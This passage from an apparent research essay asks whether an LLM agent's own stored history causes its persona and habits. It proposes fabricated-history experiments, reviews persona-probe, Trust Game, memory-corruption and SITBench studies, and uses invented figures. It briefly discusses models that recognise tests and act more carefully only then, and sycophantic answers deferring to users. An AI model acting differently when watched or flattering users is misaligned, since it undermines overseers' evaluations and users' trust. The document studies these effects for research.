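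These gaps are small compared with the distance between the model's representations of false and true statements. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), fine-tuning raised the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05 on Llama, and character training raised them by 0.12. Training a model on bad medical advice, which is known to make models broadly harmful, raised falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the lighter methods change what the model says but barely change how it represents truth.

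Challenges to the persona's beliefs gave a similar result. The researchers put one of the false beliefs into the model's own reply and then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama defended the belief 14% of the time after fine-tuning and 62% after character training. The rates with a system prompt or facts were lower than with fine-tuning. The model often backed down while still speaking as the character.

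An experimenter working with Wren could add a similar challenge to each step of her ladder. If Dr Hale writes "the ledger is always fine, just send them", a Wren with a one-line description may give in more often than one with a detailed history, even if both check equally often when nobody objects.

### Controls with other people's facts

Sturgeon and colleagues also replaced the persona's 32 facts with other text, so theirs is one of the few studies with controls resembling the three-part split of a history's effect. One control used facts drawn at random from the other 14 personas. Two others used general knowledge, one copied from Wikipedia and the other generated in its style. The table shows the probe gap between the persona's false beliefs and other falsehoods. The two models have different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

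| Text in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the persona | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts about other personas | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Text from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Generated text in Wikipedia's style | +0.33 | −2.24 |

The main text of the paper says that the controls do not reproduce the effect, but on Llama, general knowledge produced about 40% of the gap and facts about the wrong people produced 76%. The appendix does report this, and describes the specific person's contribution as "a small additional boost". On Qwen, only the persona's own facts produced a positive gap, which would favour an effect specific to the persona. But the generated text moved the gap further in the opposite direction than the persona's facts moved it, so something other than personas strongly influences the measure.

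The Llama column's +0.88 is also a problem because it comes from layer 30. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their plain-text probe did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 when they checked it on statements in chat format, so they chose the later layer for their main results. The 76% is therefore weak evidence of how much of a persona depends on its particular facts.

The random facts weren't a fabricated history either, because they mixed fragments of up to 14 lives and didn't describe a coherent person. Giving the model all 32 of Curie's facts and then testing it on Darwin's beliefs would have been closer to one. These controls also measured only probe scores, whereas a claim about Wren is about its behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues did find that probe scores were linked to behaviour in their fine-tuned models, which defended about 7% of statements with low scores and 27% of those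 with high scores. They accept that the probe may partly respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

### Interchangeable histories or several sufficient causes

An easily induced persona can be interpreted in two ways. Histories may be interchangeable, so that any coherent past leads the model to the same familiar character, whatever events it contains. Or several different inputs may each be enough to produce the behaviour, including the agent's own history. Showing that another input can produce the behaviour therefore doesn't rule out the agent's history as the actual cause.

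On the invented ladder, Wren made dry remarks in 85 of 100 runs with the profile and 87 with the profile and Wren's own history. The history seems to add nothing when the profile is present, but no step tested the history without the profile. If Wren's diary is full of dry remarks, the diary alone might be enough to sustain the tone. The table shows two possibilities that give the same results on every step tested.

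| Material in the prompt | Dry remarks if the history is enough by itself | Dry remarks if the history has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 8 | 8 |
| Profile | 85 | 85 |
| Own history | 80 | 8 |
| Profile and own history | 87 | 87 |

Only the third row distinguishes them, and it indicates whether Wren's humour would persist under a new persona file. To fill it in, the experimenter removes the persona file and any other description of Wren's character, then runs the agent on its history alone.

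The odds calculation explains how a history that induces the persona well by itself can seem to have no effect when the model is also given a profile. Two extra facts raise the probability of the persona from 50% to 94% if the model has already read six, but only from 94% to 99.6% if it has read eight. The facts multiply the odds by the same factor both times, but the second increase in probability is only about an eighth as large, and an experimenter with 50 runs per condition would probably miss it.

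Equal rates with an invented backstory and with Wren's own history don't prove that the two have the same effect either, because average rates can match even when behaviour differs between tasks. With the backstory, Wren might open the ledger before about half of all invoice runs, whatever their size. With its own history, it might open the ledger before every large run but hardly any small ones.

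Easy induction refutes the claim that an agent could have acquired its persona only through its own past. It also makes the agent's own history less likely to have a large effect on behaviours that other inputs produce at the same rate. An experiment that replaces Wren's record with a fabricated one would be needed to test whether the record affects those behaviours in Wren itself. The test invoice is the most promising behaviour for that experiment, because it appeared in at most 2 of 100 runs without Wren's own history and in 45 with it.

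## Replacing the agent's history with a fabricated one

If Wren sends test invoices because of what its record contains, a copy of Wren with the same character but a different record should stop sending them. Testing this requires a fabricated history that gives readers the same impression of Wren's character.

No published study appears to have replaced an agent's own autobiography with a fabricated one matched to its profile. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It swapped memories between simulated agents with different personas, and the recipients' scores on personality measures moved about 60% of the way towards the donors'. The memories carried the donors' voice and outlook as well as their experiences, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the shift. Studies of game records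 and user profiles provide other parts of the method.

### Writing the replacements

The experimenter starts by extracting Wren's profile from its record. She marks each sentence in the memory file as an event ("forty clients paid twice"), a habit ("since April I have sent Dr Hale one test invoice first") or a trait ("I like things tidy"). She will replace the events and habits and keep the traits. She also lists traits that the events only imply. The March entry, for example, suggests that Wren admits its mistakes and minds wasting Dr Hale's time. A second person should list the implied traits independently, because any trait left off the list could differ between the histories unnoticed.

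She then writes several replacement histories, each of which should match the original in four ways:

- Length: the same number of entries and about the same number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer.
- Style: the same person, sentence length and amount of detail.
- Emotional tone: an equally serious mistake, with as much blame and as good or bad an ending.
- Coherence: dates, names and amounts that agree with one another and with the other files that Wren can open.

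When the agent wrote the original entry, the best way to match its style is to have it write the replacement too. The experimenter can take a copy of Wren through a scripted March in which it overwrites the calendar, much as Liang and colleagues scripted their sessions. The experimenter then gives the entry it writes to fresh copies that never went through that March.

Even text meant to be irrelevant needs screening. One experiment with GPT-5.2 used PersistBench, a benchmark that gives a model a list of memories about a user and then asks a question. To test whether an instruction to use memories cautiously works differently when the list is longer, the experimenter doubled each list by writing one new memory for every existing one. A new memory failed the screening if it repeated or contradicted another, or if it introduced a fact that could cause the behaviour under study. The new memories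 went at the start of the list so that the original ones kept their order and stayed closest to the question. The model that judged the answers was always given the doubled list, so that its own context stayed constant.

The instruction reduced the rate of sycophantic answers, which defer too much to the user's remembered beliefs, from 58% to 41.5% with the original lists and from 50% to 31.5% with the doubled lists. The reduction was 2 points larger with the doubled lists, but the 97.5% interval ran from −7.5 to 12 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether length matters. Even careful screening did not isolate length, because the added memories had content of their own and moved the old ones further from the start of the list. These were memories about users, but an experimenter can screen a fabricated diary in the same way, for example by checking that the calendar entry doesn't mention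 unpaid bills, which could prompt Wren to open the ledger.

Before using the replacements, she checks that readers infer the same profile from them as from the original. Each reader sees one history, without knowing whether it is the original, and rates Wren on the listed traits. Suppose 50 readers of the original rate Wren's carefulness at 4.1 out of 5 on average, and 50 readers of a replacement rate it at 4.0. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.3 to 0.5. She can rule out a difference of more than half a point, but not a smaller one, so she should decide in advance how large a difference she will accept. She should also have the model that runs Wren rate the histories in separate sessions, because it may pick up cues that people miss.

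### What each control rules out

A same-profile history is the main comparison, but it can't explain a difference by itself. Five controls answer different questions:

- A neutral history measures how much any extra text of the same length changes the behaviour.
- A same-profile history contains different events but suggests the same character, like the two lives in the thought experiment by He and Yu. If the behaviour is equally common with it, the agent's particular events were not necessary.
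- An opposite-lesson history keeps the events and reverses the conclusion the agent draws from them. If the behaviour changes, the stored conclusion matters, and the event alone is not enough.
- A shuffled history keeps the sentences or entries and changes their order. If the behaviour stays the same, it doesn't depend on the sequence.
- Another agent's record is a real history that belongs to a different agent. Nobody invented it, so it helps to show whether the model reacts to signs of fabrication, but it usually implies a different profile too.

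The table applies four of these controls to one entry from Wren's diary. It omits the control that substitutes another agent's record, because that replaces the whole diary. Each version of the entry has 33 words. The last column gives the prediction for each version if the March event makes Wren check the ledger before sending the October invoices.

| Version | Diary entry | Expected rate of ledger checks |
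|---|---|---|
| Original | I sent the March invoices without opening the payments ledger. Forty clients paid twice, and Dr Hale spent a week on refunds. Five minutes with the ledger would have saved her that week. | High |
| Neutral | The office printer always takes paper from its lower tray. The car park has twelve spaces, and the gate closes at seven. Spare keys for both doors hang beside the desk in reception. | Low |
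| Same profile, different event | I edited the March calendar without saving a copy first. Forty clients lost appointments, and Dr Hale spent a week on rebooking. Five minutes making a copy would have saved her that week. | Low, but Wren copies the calendar more often |
| Same event, opposite lesson | I sent the March invoices without opening the payments ledger. Forty clients paid twice, and Dr Hale spent a week on refunds. Even so, opening the ledger every month would waste more time. | High if the event is enough, low if Wren follows the lesson |
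| Shuffled | Five minutes with the ledger would have saved her that week. Forty clients paid twice, and Dr Hale spent a week on refunds. I sent the March invoices without opening the payments ledger. | High |

If Wren checks the ledger equally often with the original and the calendar entry, and rarely with the neutral one, then a diary by somebody who learns from mistakes is enough to make Wren check. The opposite-lesson entry makes Wren sound less careful, so it can't pass the blind check or replace the same-profile comparison. It can still show whether the final sentence of the original entry produced most of that entry's effect.

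Shuffling three sentences is a mild test, since a reader can easily work out what happened, but shuffling a whole diary changes more. If the April entry that introduces the test invoice comes before the March disaster, the invoice no longer looks like a response to it. The experimenter also has to remove or change the dates, or the model could put the entries back in order.

Where a history points towards a particular action, she should count how often the agent takes that action, as well as how often its behaviour changes. The robot study *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* tested robots with their own histories, with histories that had the opposite target, and with a cleared memory. It counted how often robots with the opposite history went for the target in that history. A robot merely confused by the replacement might miss both targets. Similarly, if the calendar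 entry makes Wren skip the ledger and also stop copying the calendar, the replacement has probably disrupted its behaviour generally.

### Replacing a record of eighty rounds

The most dramatic replacement result so far comes from games. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of a language model play the same partners for 500 rounds. They used four games in which each player is tempted to act selfishly although everyone does better if all cooperate:

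- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 200 points each if both cooperate and 100 each if both defect, but a player who defects alone gets 300.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or put it in a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains a bonus of 2 and the higher one pays a penalty of 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
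- In the Trust Game, two players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. A player who defects alone can get 20.

The seven models were two Llama models (3.3-70B and 4-Scout-17B), two sizes of GPT-OSS (20B and 120B), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B. None is a current frontier model. Each prompt listed the moves and payoffs of the most recent 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Liu and colleagues also told the model that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked it to reason briefly before choosing. They ran every combination three times.

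The researchers found that cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, cooperated in 92.7% of its Trust Game moves when it could see two rounds, but in 7.3% when it could see 80. The researchers classed the other ten combinations as immune, meaning at least 95% cooperation at every history length, although one of them, Qwen in the Trust Game, fell to 90.2% when it could see ten rounds.

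A longer record takes up more of the prompt and also contains more past defections, so these results can't show which of the two reduces cooperation. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the record at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. In the most extreme version, they invented 78 rounds and kept only the two most recent real ones. The table shows the share of cooperative moves for the five models they tested, along with their earlier result for models that saw only two real rounds.

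| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

The full record and the mostly invented one have the same number of rounds in the same format. If length alone had suppressed cooperation, Llama-3.3-70B would have stayed near 6.9%. The increase of about 90 points must therefore come from the content of the record. (The appendix gives Llama's rate as 95.87% in its text and 97.43% in its table, which makes no difference to this conclusion.)

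The last column shows that hiding 78 real rounds alone raised Llama's rate to 50.8%, so nearly half of the increase from the replacement could come from losing a record full of defections. The rest appeared only with the invented cooperation. Adding those invented rounds also lengthened the prompt, so the effects of content and length can't be separated. For GPT-OSS-20B, hiding the old rounds accounted for about 25 points of the 33-point increase, and the invented rounds added little.

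Cooperation generally fell as Liu and colleagues left more real rounds in place. Llama cooperated in 91.2% of moves with five real rounds, 65.8% with ten and 31.6% with forty. The last two figures are rough because each comes from three runs that varied widely, with standard deviations of 29 and 35 points.

These percentages describe pairs of agents over a whole match, and the effect on a single choice may be smaller. Both players were copies of the same model, and both appear to have received altered records. Once the invented rounds led them to cooperate, their two real rounds also showed cooperation, which encouraged more of it. The same feedback complicates the finding by Liu and colleagues that Llama, when told to answer without reasoning, cooperated in 100% of moves even with 80 rounds visible. Those rounds contained no defections, so the result doesn't show that Llama would have overlooked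 a bad record without reasoning.

A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma is a better-matched comparison. Both of its histories were mostly invented, so artificiality can't easily explain differences in behaviour between them. One history showed only cooperation, and the other mixed cooperation with defection in proportions based on the real play. With two real rounds left, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of moves after the first history and 3.1% after the second. Mistral's rates were 52.4% and 28.8%, while both Llama models stayed at about 100% with either history.

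### Why a game record is not a life story

The invented rounds in the Trust Game are evidence about the other player. A partner who has cooperated 78 times will probably cooperate again, so almost any sensible player would respond to that record, regardless of the player's own character. The agents had no persona beyond "Player 1" or "Player 2". A life story might influence behaviour less directly, by changing how an agent approaches a task whose outcome its past doesn't help it predict.

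The replacement also changed both the agent's past moves and its partner's. To isolate the effect of the agent's own past, Liu and colleagues would have had to change only the agent's moves. Because the replacement turned a frequent defector into a constant cooperator, it changed the profile as well as the events. Among the controls for Wren, it is closest to a diary in which Wren has always checked the ledger and the invoices have always been right. Given that diary, Wren might check the ledger in October simply because that is the procedure it records.

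The study supports one step of the argument about persona histories, that an agent responds to the record it can see, regardless of what actually happened. In some Trust Game matches, Liu and colleagues showed one player a record of two rounds and the other a record of 80. Both had played the same match, but among copies of Llama-4-Scout, the player with the short record cooperated in 32.3% of moves and the player with the long record in 4.2%.

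### What a record of drift leaves open

Researchers often log how an agent's description of itself changes and then look for the experiences that caused the change. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) records such changes in a simulation of 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where an agent dies if it runs out of water. Each agent has a fixed original profile and an editable copy, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. When an agent's new memories reach a set level of importance, the harness shows the model both profiles and some of the memories and lets it revise the copy.

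In nine pilot runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception. An agent called Seraveth, for instance, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Seraveth may have learned this from wasting time in the desert. However, the harness had prompted the model to compare two descriptions of itself and decide whether it had changed, which may invite this sort of confession, and Haiku's training may also favour it. Ng and colleagues say that their data can't separate these explanations, and call for a condition without personas.

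Running Haiku without a persona would show whether it adds such boundaries anyway. To test whether the events in the desert matter, an experimenter could add a replacement arm, freezing Seraveth just before it revises its profile and swapping its memories for those of an invented stay in the same desert, with the same length and tone. In the invented stay, Seraveth would have been busy every day and made its mistakes in trading. If the boundary about inaction appears equally often with either set of memories, Seraveth's idleness can't explain it. If the invented memories lead to boundaries about trading instead, the events do influence what the agent writes.

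Freezing the agents at that point would also avoid survivorship bias, since a log of revisions includes only agents that lived long enough to make them. In one pilot run, an agent called Hale revised its identity five times and came to describe itself as capable of self-deception, but in six other runs it died before it could reflect. In a separate study of 75 agent histories, only eight agents revised their profiles. With revisions this rare, an experimenter would need many copies of each frozen agent to compare two sets of memories.

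Even then, the outcome would be a change in how agents describe themselves. The simulation doesn't enforce the boundaries, and Ng and colleagues did not test whether agents kept to them. Counting boundaries can also mislead. In one run, agents with ruthless personas gained nine boundaries in total, but their net gain in boundaries that protect others was only one.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment that restores an agent's original self-description after a period under an edited one. The agent runs on gpt-4.1-mini, and its original description calls for careful, qualified answers. The edited version calls for short, decisive ones, and the agent builds up memories under it while users reward speed and confidence. The experimenter then restores the original description, keeps the memories, and tests the agent on tasks such as handling a suspicious payment. The other conditions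 are the original description without memories and the edited description with and without them.

If the restored agent still gives hasty answers, something in its memories is sustaining the habit. That could be the users' stated preference for speed or the blunt manner in which the agent wrote the memories. An extra condition could separate the two by giving the agent fabricated memories of the same users, written in the careful manner.

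### How a fabricated history can fail

An invented history may read as artificial because it tends to give every event a point, while real logs contain interruptions, unfinished jobs and days when nothing happens. If the agent behaves differently with the invented history, the cause could be this tidiness. To guard against this, the experimenter can have the same writer reword the real events too. She can also show people a reworded real entry beside an invented one and ask which is real. If they choose correctly in 54 of 100 independent trials, the 95% interval runs from 44% to 64%, which is consistent with guessing but also with a modest ability to tell.

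Models seem to accept small false details readily. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 that rewrote its memory each night from the day's conversations. In some conversations, Zou replaced details with plausible false ones, or replaced whole turns with earlier turns by the same speaker. The agent stored the false details as fact even when another turn gave the correct version. It answered 40% of the questions about those details correctly, compared with 75% when the conversations were unaltered.

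Zou nevertheless suggests, on indirect evidence, that the model can tell corrupted text from real events. The experiment tested whether corruption helps an agent apply what it has learned to new tasks, as dreaming does in one theory of sleep, and it did not help in any of 30 runs. The model may have recognised the corruption, or it may have accepted every false detail and gained nothing from it. The false memories are more direct evidence. They suggest that one wrong detail in Wren's diary would probably go unnoticed, but they provide little evidence about whether a whole invented past would.

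A diary's style can also convey unintended traits. If the writer makes the invoice diary more apologetic than the calendar diary, Wren may check the ledger more often because the invoice diary sounds anxious. Liang and colleagues compared notes with transcripts of the same sessions and found that wording can matter a great deal. The remedy is to write each set of events in both styles. These invented figures show how often Wren checks the ledger with each combination of events and style.

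| Events | Apologetic style | Matter-of-fact style |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 70% | 50% |
| Calendar | 60% | 40% |

Changing the events makes a 10-point difference in either style, and changing the style makes a 20-point difference. An experimenter who compared only the apologetic invoice diary with the matter-of-fact calendar diary would find a 30-point difference and might attribute all of it to the events.

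Finally, the model may detect that it is being tested. If it detects this with every history, it may check the ledger each time, and the histories will look equally ineffective. If it detects this only with the fabricated histories, perhaps because a date is wrong or the accounts show no refunds from the March disaster, it may be more careful only in those runs. That could hide a real effect of Wren's own history or reverse its apparent direction.

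Nobody appears to have measured how often models recognise a fabricated persona history. The experimenter can search the model's reasoning for remarks about tests or false memories, and compare how often such remarks occur with each history. She can also ask some copies, after they have sent the invoices, whether anything in their memory seemed wrong. Asking earlier would plant the suspicion she is trying to detect. Low counts on both checks are only weak evidence that the models didn't notice the fabrication, because a model can respond to an oddity in its prompt without mentioning it.

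## Testing two histories that share one profile

When an experimenter compares an agent's own history with a fabricated one, the model may react to signs of invention that only the fabricated one contains. She can avoid this by inventing two lives that fit the same profile, giving each to a copy of the agent, and comparing the copies. In their Situated Identity Test, He and Yu use pairs of this kind to check whether an agent's replies are correct for one particular life, so a test of character needs a modified version.

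### One profile, two correct answers

The two Maras are engineers from Montana with identical profiles, but one has lived in Kyoto and the other worked in Seattle. If someone asks where she found the best matcha near the Kamo River, the Kyoto Mara should answer from her record. The Seattle Mara should say she never lived in Japan rather than invent a tea shop.

He and Yu therefore require appropriate ignorance as well as appropriate knowledge. Appropriate ignorance means that an agent doesn't claim experiences or training that its recorded life lacks, even if the model knows the subject well. Under one of the test's policies, the agent may say that it never studied cardiology but can explain bypass surgery as a general assistant. A stricter policy rules out general knowledge.

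The scorer treats a claim as false for being absent from the record only where He and Yu have declared the record complete, as they do for a household's pets in 2021. If Mara's record never mentions cereal, the scorer doesn't treat a remark about eating cereal as false.

### The profile-collision theorem

He and Yu prove that no agent can do well on average across such lives if it sees only their shared profile. Suppose m lives share a profile, and each life has its own set of valid replies to a question. The proof has four steps:

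1. The agent receives the same profile and question whichever life the experimenter has in mind, so it gives each possible reply with the same probability every time.
2. Let v₁ be the probability that its reply is valid for the first life, v₂ for the second, and so on up to vₘ.
3. If no reply is valid for more than one life, these outcomes exclude one another, so v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ ≤ 1.
4. Dividing by m shows that the average validity is at most 1/m.

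For example, a profile-only Mara might deny having lived in Japan in 70% of replies, name the right tea shop in 10% and invent another shop in 20%. Her replies would be valid 70% of the time for the Seattle life and 10% for the Kyoto life, an average of 40%. If she always denied having lived in Japan, all her replies would be valid for the Seattle life and none for the Kyoto life, an average of 50%, which is the highest possible for two lives.

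The bound holds under three conditions:

- The agent receives no other information that differs between the lives. A different name, an internal identifier or one retrieved memory would break this condition.
- The question, the instructions and the rest of the conversation are the same for every life.
- No reply is valid for two of the lives. Both Maras can truthfully say that they come from Montana, so the bound doesn't cover a question about their home state.

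The theorem also wouldn't cover a longer profile that mentions Kyoto. But the proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so a more capable model can't beat the bound. Alpay and Alpay's proposition about two worlds with identical archives uses the same reasoning.

An experimenter can infer from the theorem that if an agent's true average on such questions is above 1/m, some information that differs between the lives must have reached the agent. The theorem doesn't predict what an agent will do with a history.

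### Eight kinds of question

SITBench, the benchmark that implements the test, is to contain 50 invented lives in 25 pairs, with 250 to 500 events in each life. A program compares the two profiles in each pair at five dates and rejects the pair if the profiles differ on any of them. Each life gets 200 questions, for a total of 10,000. The examples below are invented for the two Maras.

| What the question tests | Share | Example | Typical failure |
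|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded event | 15% | Which city did you work in during your twenties? | Omitting or inventing it |
| A false premise | 15% | What did you like about Japan? (to the Seattle Mara) | Accepting the premise |
| The source of knowledge | 15% | What did your cardiology course cover? | Claiming training she never had |
| A point in time | 12.5% | What is your flat in Kyoto like? (set before the move) | Revealing later events |
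| The listener | 10% | What did your friend tell you in confidence? (from a stranger) | Telling the wrong person |
| A changed belief | 10% | What did you use to think of remote work? | Giving her present view |
| Pressure to accept a false past | 12.5% | You told me yesterday that you grew up in Paris. | Adopting the claim |
| Memory across sessions | 10% | What nickname did we choose for the project? | Forgetting it, or giving the other life's |

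Scoring has two stages. First, a program lists the reply's actions (answering, abstaining, rejecting the premise or withholding information) and its claims about the person. The program is given the possible answers from both lives, always in the same order, but isn't told which life the agent has. A second program then compares the list with a hidden set of requirements for that agent's life. A correct statement doesn't cancel a forbidden one, so the Seattle Mara fails if she says she never lived in Japan and then recalls a shop by the river.

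The second program also checks the list against the other life's requirements. A reply can be valid for the agent's own life, the other life, both or neither. Lineage attribution accuracy is the share of replies that are valid only for the agent's own life.

### What the pilot found

In August 2026, He and Yu ran a pilot on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 with two pairs of lives. Each model received 22 questions in each of nine configurations, which differed in what the prompt contained besides the question. Only ten of the 22 questions met the theorem's conditions, and the attribution figures come from those ten.

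| Configuration | Material in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing about the person | 0% | 0% |
| B | The profile | 0% | 0% |
| C | The profile and instructions, such as not to invent events | 0% | 0% |
| D | C and the whole history, including events after the date of the question | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| E | C and five records retrieved from the whole history | 91.7% | 91.7% |
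| F | C and five records retrieved from before the date of the question | 100% | 100% |
| G | C and a structured record of memories, beliefs, relationships and knowledge at that date | 100% | 100% |
| H | G and notes on which records the agent may use or disclose | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| I | C and exactly the relevant evidence | 100% | 100% |

Attribution was therefore 0% without the history and 87.5% to 100% with it. The differences among the last six rows mean very little. He and Yu average within each life before averaging across lives, and their percentages fit ten questions split three, three, two and two across four lives. With that split, one wrong answer lowers the score by 8.3 or 12.5 points, so each figure below 100% reflects a single wrong answer.

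The ten questions appear to be the six about recorded events and the four about an earlier session, because the scores on those two kinds reproduce every attribution figure except Claude's 87.5% in configuration H. Claude had perfect scores on both kinds there, and the paper's text gives its attribution as 100%, so the 87.5% is probably an error in the table.

Profile-only agents scored 0%, well below the theorem's limit of 50%. Between 91.7% and 100% of their replies matched neither life, and at most 8.3%, or one reply, matched the wrong one. Some answers, such as the project nicknames Kestrel and Osprey, were almost impossible to guess from a profile. The result is consistent with the theorem, as any figure up to 50% would have been.

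An agent also gets the mark "neither" whether it admits it doesn't know the nickname or makes up a third one. The attribution figures therefore can't show how often profile-only agents invent memories, the fault illustrated by the tea-shop example.

Having the history did not always keep a model from claiming knowledge its persona should lack. With the whole history in the prompt, both models failed both questions about the source of knowledge. Even when given exactly the relevant evidence, Claude once volunteered biochemistry from its training and claimed a medical education that the persona's life did not include. Averaged over all eight kinds of question, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.4% with the whole history and Claude 67.2%, although both had attribution rates of 91.7%. These averages are rough because most kinds had only two questions in the pilot.

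The scoring is another reason for caution. He and Yu scored the replies with a program that looks for keywords and patterns, then corrected the program after examining the results. Rescoring all 384 completed replies changed 69 verdicts, 48 of them on questions about an earlier session, where the old version had misclassified phrases such as "We agreed". Exactly 48 replies to those questions now count as correct, so the old version had probably marked all of them wrong. The corrections seem reasonable, but nobody has tested the new version on replies other than those used to correct it. He and Yu plan to have people check 1,000 replies but have not yet done so.

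He and Yu have also not run the planned 10,000 questions. For the main study they chose a sign-flip test, which treats each pair of lives as one observation. If a configuration makes no difference, the measured difference for each pair is as likely to be negative as positive. The test goes through every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. The pilot's two pairs have only four combinations, and two of them (the real one and the one with both signs reversed) always qualify, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5, however large the difference. He and Yu therefore present the pilot as a check that the instrument works.

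### Why attribution is not evidence of character

Configurations C and D have the same profile and instructions, but only D includes the history, so the rise from 0% to 91.7% is an effect of the history on the agent's answers. The effect is also specific to the life the agent was given, because its replies were valid for that life and not for the other. But the answers were about the past, so they show only that the history was available and that the model used it when asked, much as Wren can report what went wrong in March.

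The questions about changed beliefs come closest to testing character of the eight kinds of question. But they are still about what Mara thought at a certain time, and the record contains the answer. An agent could correctly describe her old and new views of remote work, then give advice about it that neither view influenced.

*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a way to verify changes to an agent's stored state, but it doesn't measure this kind of behaviour either. It notes that copying a stored history doesn't guarantee that an agent will pass the Situated Identity Test. If a stored history doesn't guarantee that the agent will answer questions about it correctly, it can hardly guarantee the habits we would expect that history to produce.

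### Changing one event and measuring a choice

To use the pairs to test dispositions, the experimenter should make the two lives differ in only one event. The Maras currently differ in their cities, their work and hundreds of smaller events. These differences help show whose life a reply belongs to, but if the Kyoto Mara chose a riskier investment, any of them might be responsible. Readers might also think she is more adventurous, although the two profiles are the same.

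*HabitusMem* (2026), a study of how agents remember users' preferences, contains pairs of histories that share one profile. In one type of pair, the user buys something for themselves in one history and as a gift in the other. In a pair about jasmine tea, the histories differ only in the third turn, and the question and its four possible answers stay the same. A separate call to the model checks whether the stored memory still contains the fact that the experimenters changed. These histories belong to users, but an agent's diary can have the same structure.

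SITBench's generator keeps the two profiles equal by either rejecting any event that would change a profile field or making the same change to both profiles. Because the profile includes a coarse description of personality, a study of character that used this rule could exclude the events most likely to change someone. The experimenter should instead write one personality description for both lives and leave it unchanged after the event. She should also stop the agent from rewriting it during the test, because any effect might then come from the new description.

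The two lives should contain different events of similar weight, instead of one life with an event and one without. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers gave models 100 personas, each with a fixed description. Each persona filled in a personality questionnaire, received a short notice of one of eleven life events, such as a promotion or a last day at work before retirement, wrote a reflection on the event, and then filled in the questionnaire again.

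In a validation run on eight models, repeating the questionnaire without an event changed the average trait score by 0.025 to 0.080 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.100 to 0.237 points after an event and a reflection. But much of this change did not match the event. In studies of people, conscientiousness tends to rise after a promotion and fall after retirement. Among the personas, it rose in 69% after a promotion and in 64% after retirement (medians across eleven models). The retirement result suggests that part of the response is a general tendency to become more conscientious after a change at work. Comparing promotion only with no event would have missed this and led to the conclusion that the models respond to promotions as people do.

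Wang and colleagues also had the personas make decisions in ten scenarios. Changes in the questionnaire scores correlated very weakly with changes in these decisions, at between 0.003 and 0.105 across the eight models. Ten decisions are a coarse measure, and noise would lower the correlations. Still, an experimenter who wants to know about Wren's choices should measure them directly.

Wren's two lives could share the whole diary except the March entry, which records the double payments in the invoice life and the overwritten calendar in the calendar life. The experimenter gives each Wren two jobs in separate runs, the October invoices and a change to the calendar, and mentions the past in neither. The tool log shows whether Wren opened the ledger before handling the invoices, and whether it copied the calendar before changing it. These figures are invented and assume 200 runs for each combination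 of life and job.

| Material in the prompt | Opens the ledger first | Copies the calendar first |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 30% | 25% |
| Profile and shared diary, without the March entry | 45% | 38% |
| Invoice life | 64% | 41% |
| Calendar life | 52% | 55% |

The Wren with the invoice history opens the ledger 12 percentage points more often than the Wren with the calendar history, which copies the calendar 14 points more often than the first. The average of these differences, 13 points, measures how far Wren's care matches the event in its history. If the invoice disaster had made Wren more careful by the same amount at both jobs, it would have raised the first difference and lowered the second equally, leaving the average unchanged. The 95% interval for the average, about 6 to 20 points, is narrower than the interval for either difference.

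The first two rows account for most of the ledger checking. The shared diary alone raises ledger checks from 30% to 45%, and adding the calendar entry, which has nothing to do with invoices, raises them to 52%. Without the calendar life as a comparison, the experimenter would have attributed all 19 points between 45% and 64% to the invoice disaster.

Some of the 13 points might still come from a simple reminder, because the invoice entry mentions the ledger and the calendar entry mentions a copy. Both lives should therefore mention the ledger and calendar copies in other diary entries where nothing goes wrong.

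The theorem doesn't apply to these choices, since opening the ledger is a reasonable thing to do in either life and neither life has a uniquely valid reply. A similar calculation does work. Suppose an observer sees only whether Wren opened the ledger, and guesses the invoice life if it did and the calendar life if it did not. Let p₁ be the rate of ledger checks in the invoice life and p₂ the rate in the calendar life. The observer is right with probability p₁ in the first case and 1 − p₂ in the second, so her average accuracy is

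(1 + p₁ − p₂) / 2

If Wren saw only the shared profile, the two rates would be equal, and an observer guessing from Wren's conduct which history it had would be right half the time. With the rates in the table, the observer is right 56% of the time. Both versions of Wren could probably say what went wrong in March nearly every time they were asked, so guesses based on their answers might be right close to 100% of the time. The difference between the two figures shows how much less a past can affect an agent's conduct than its answers.

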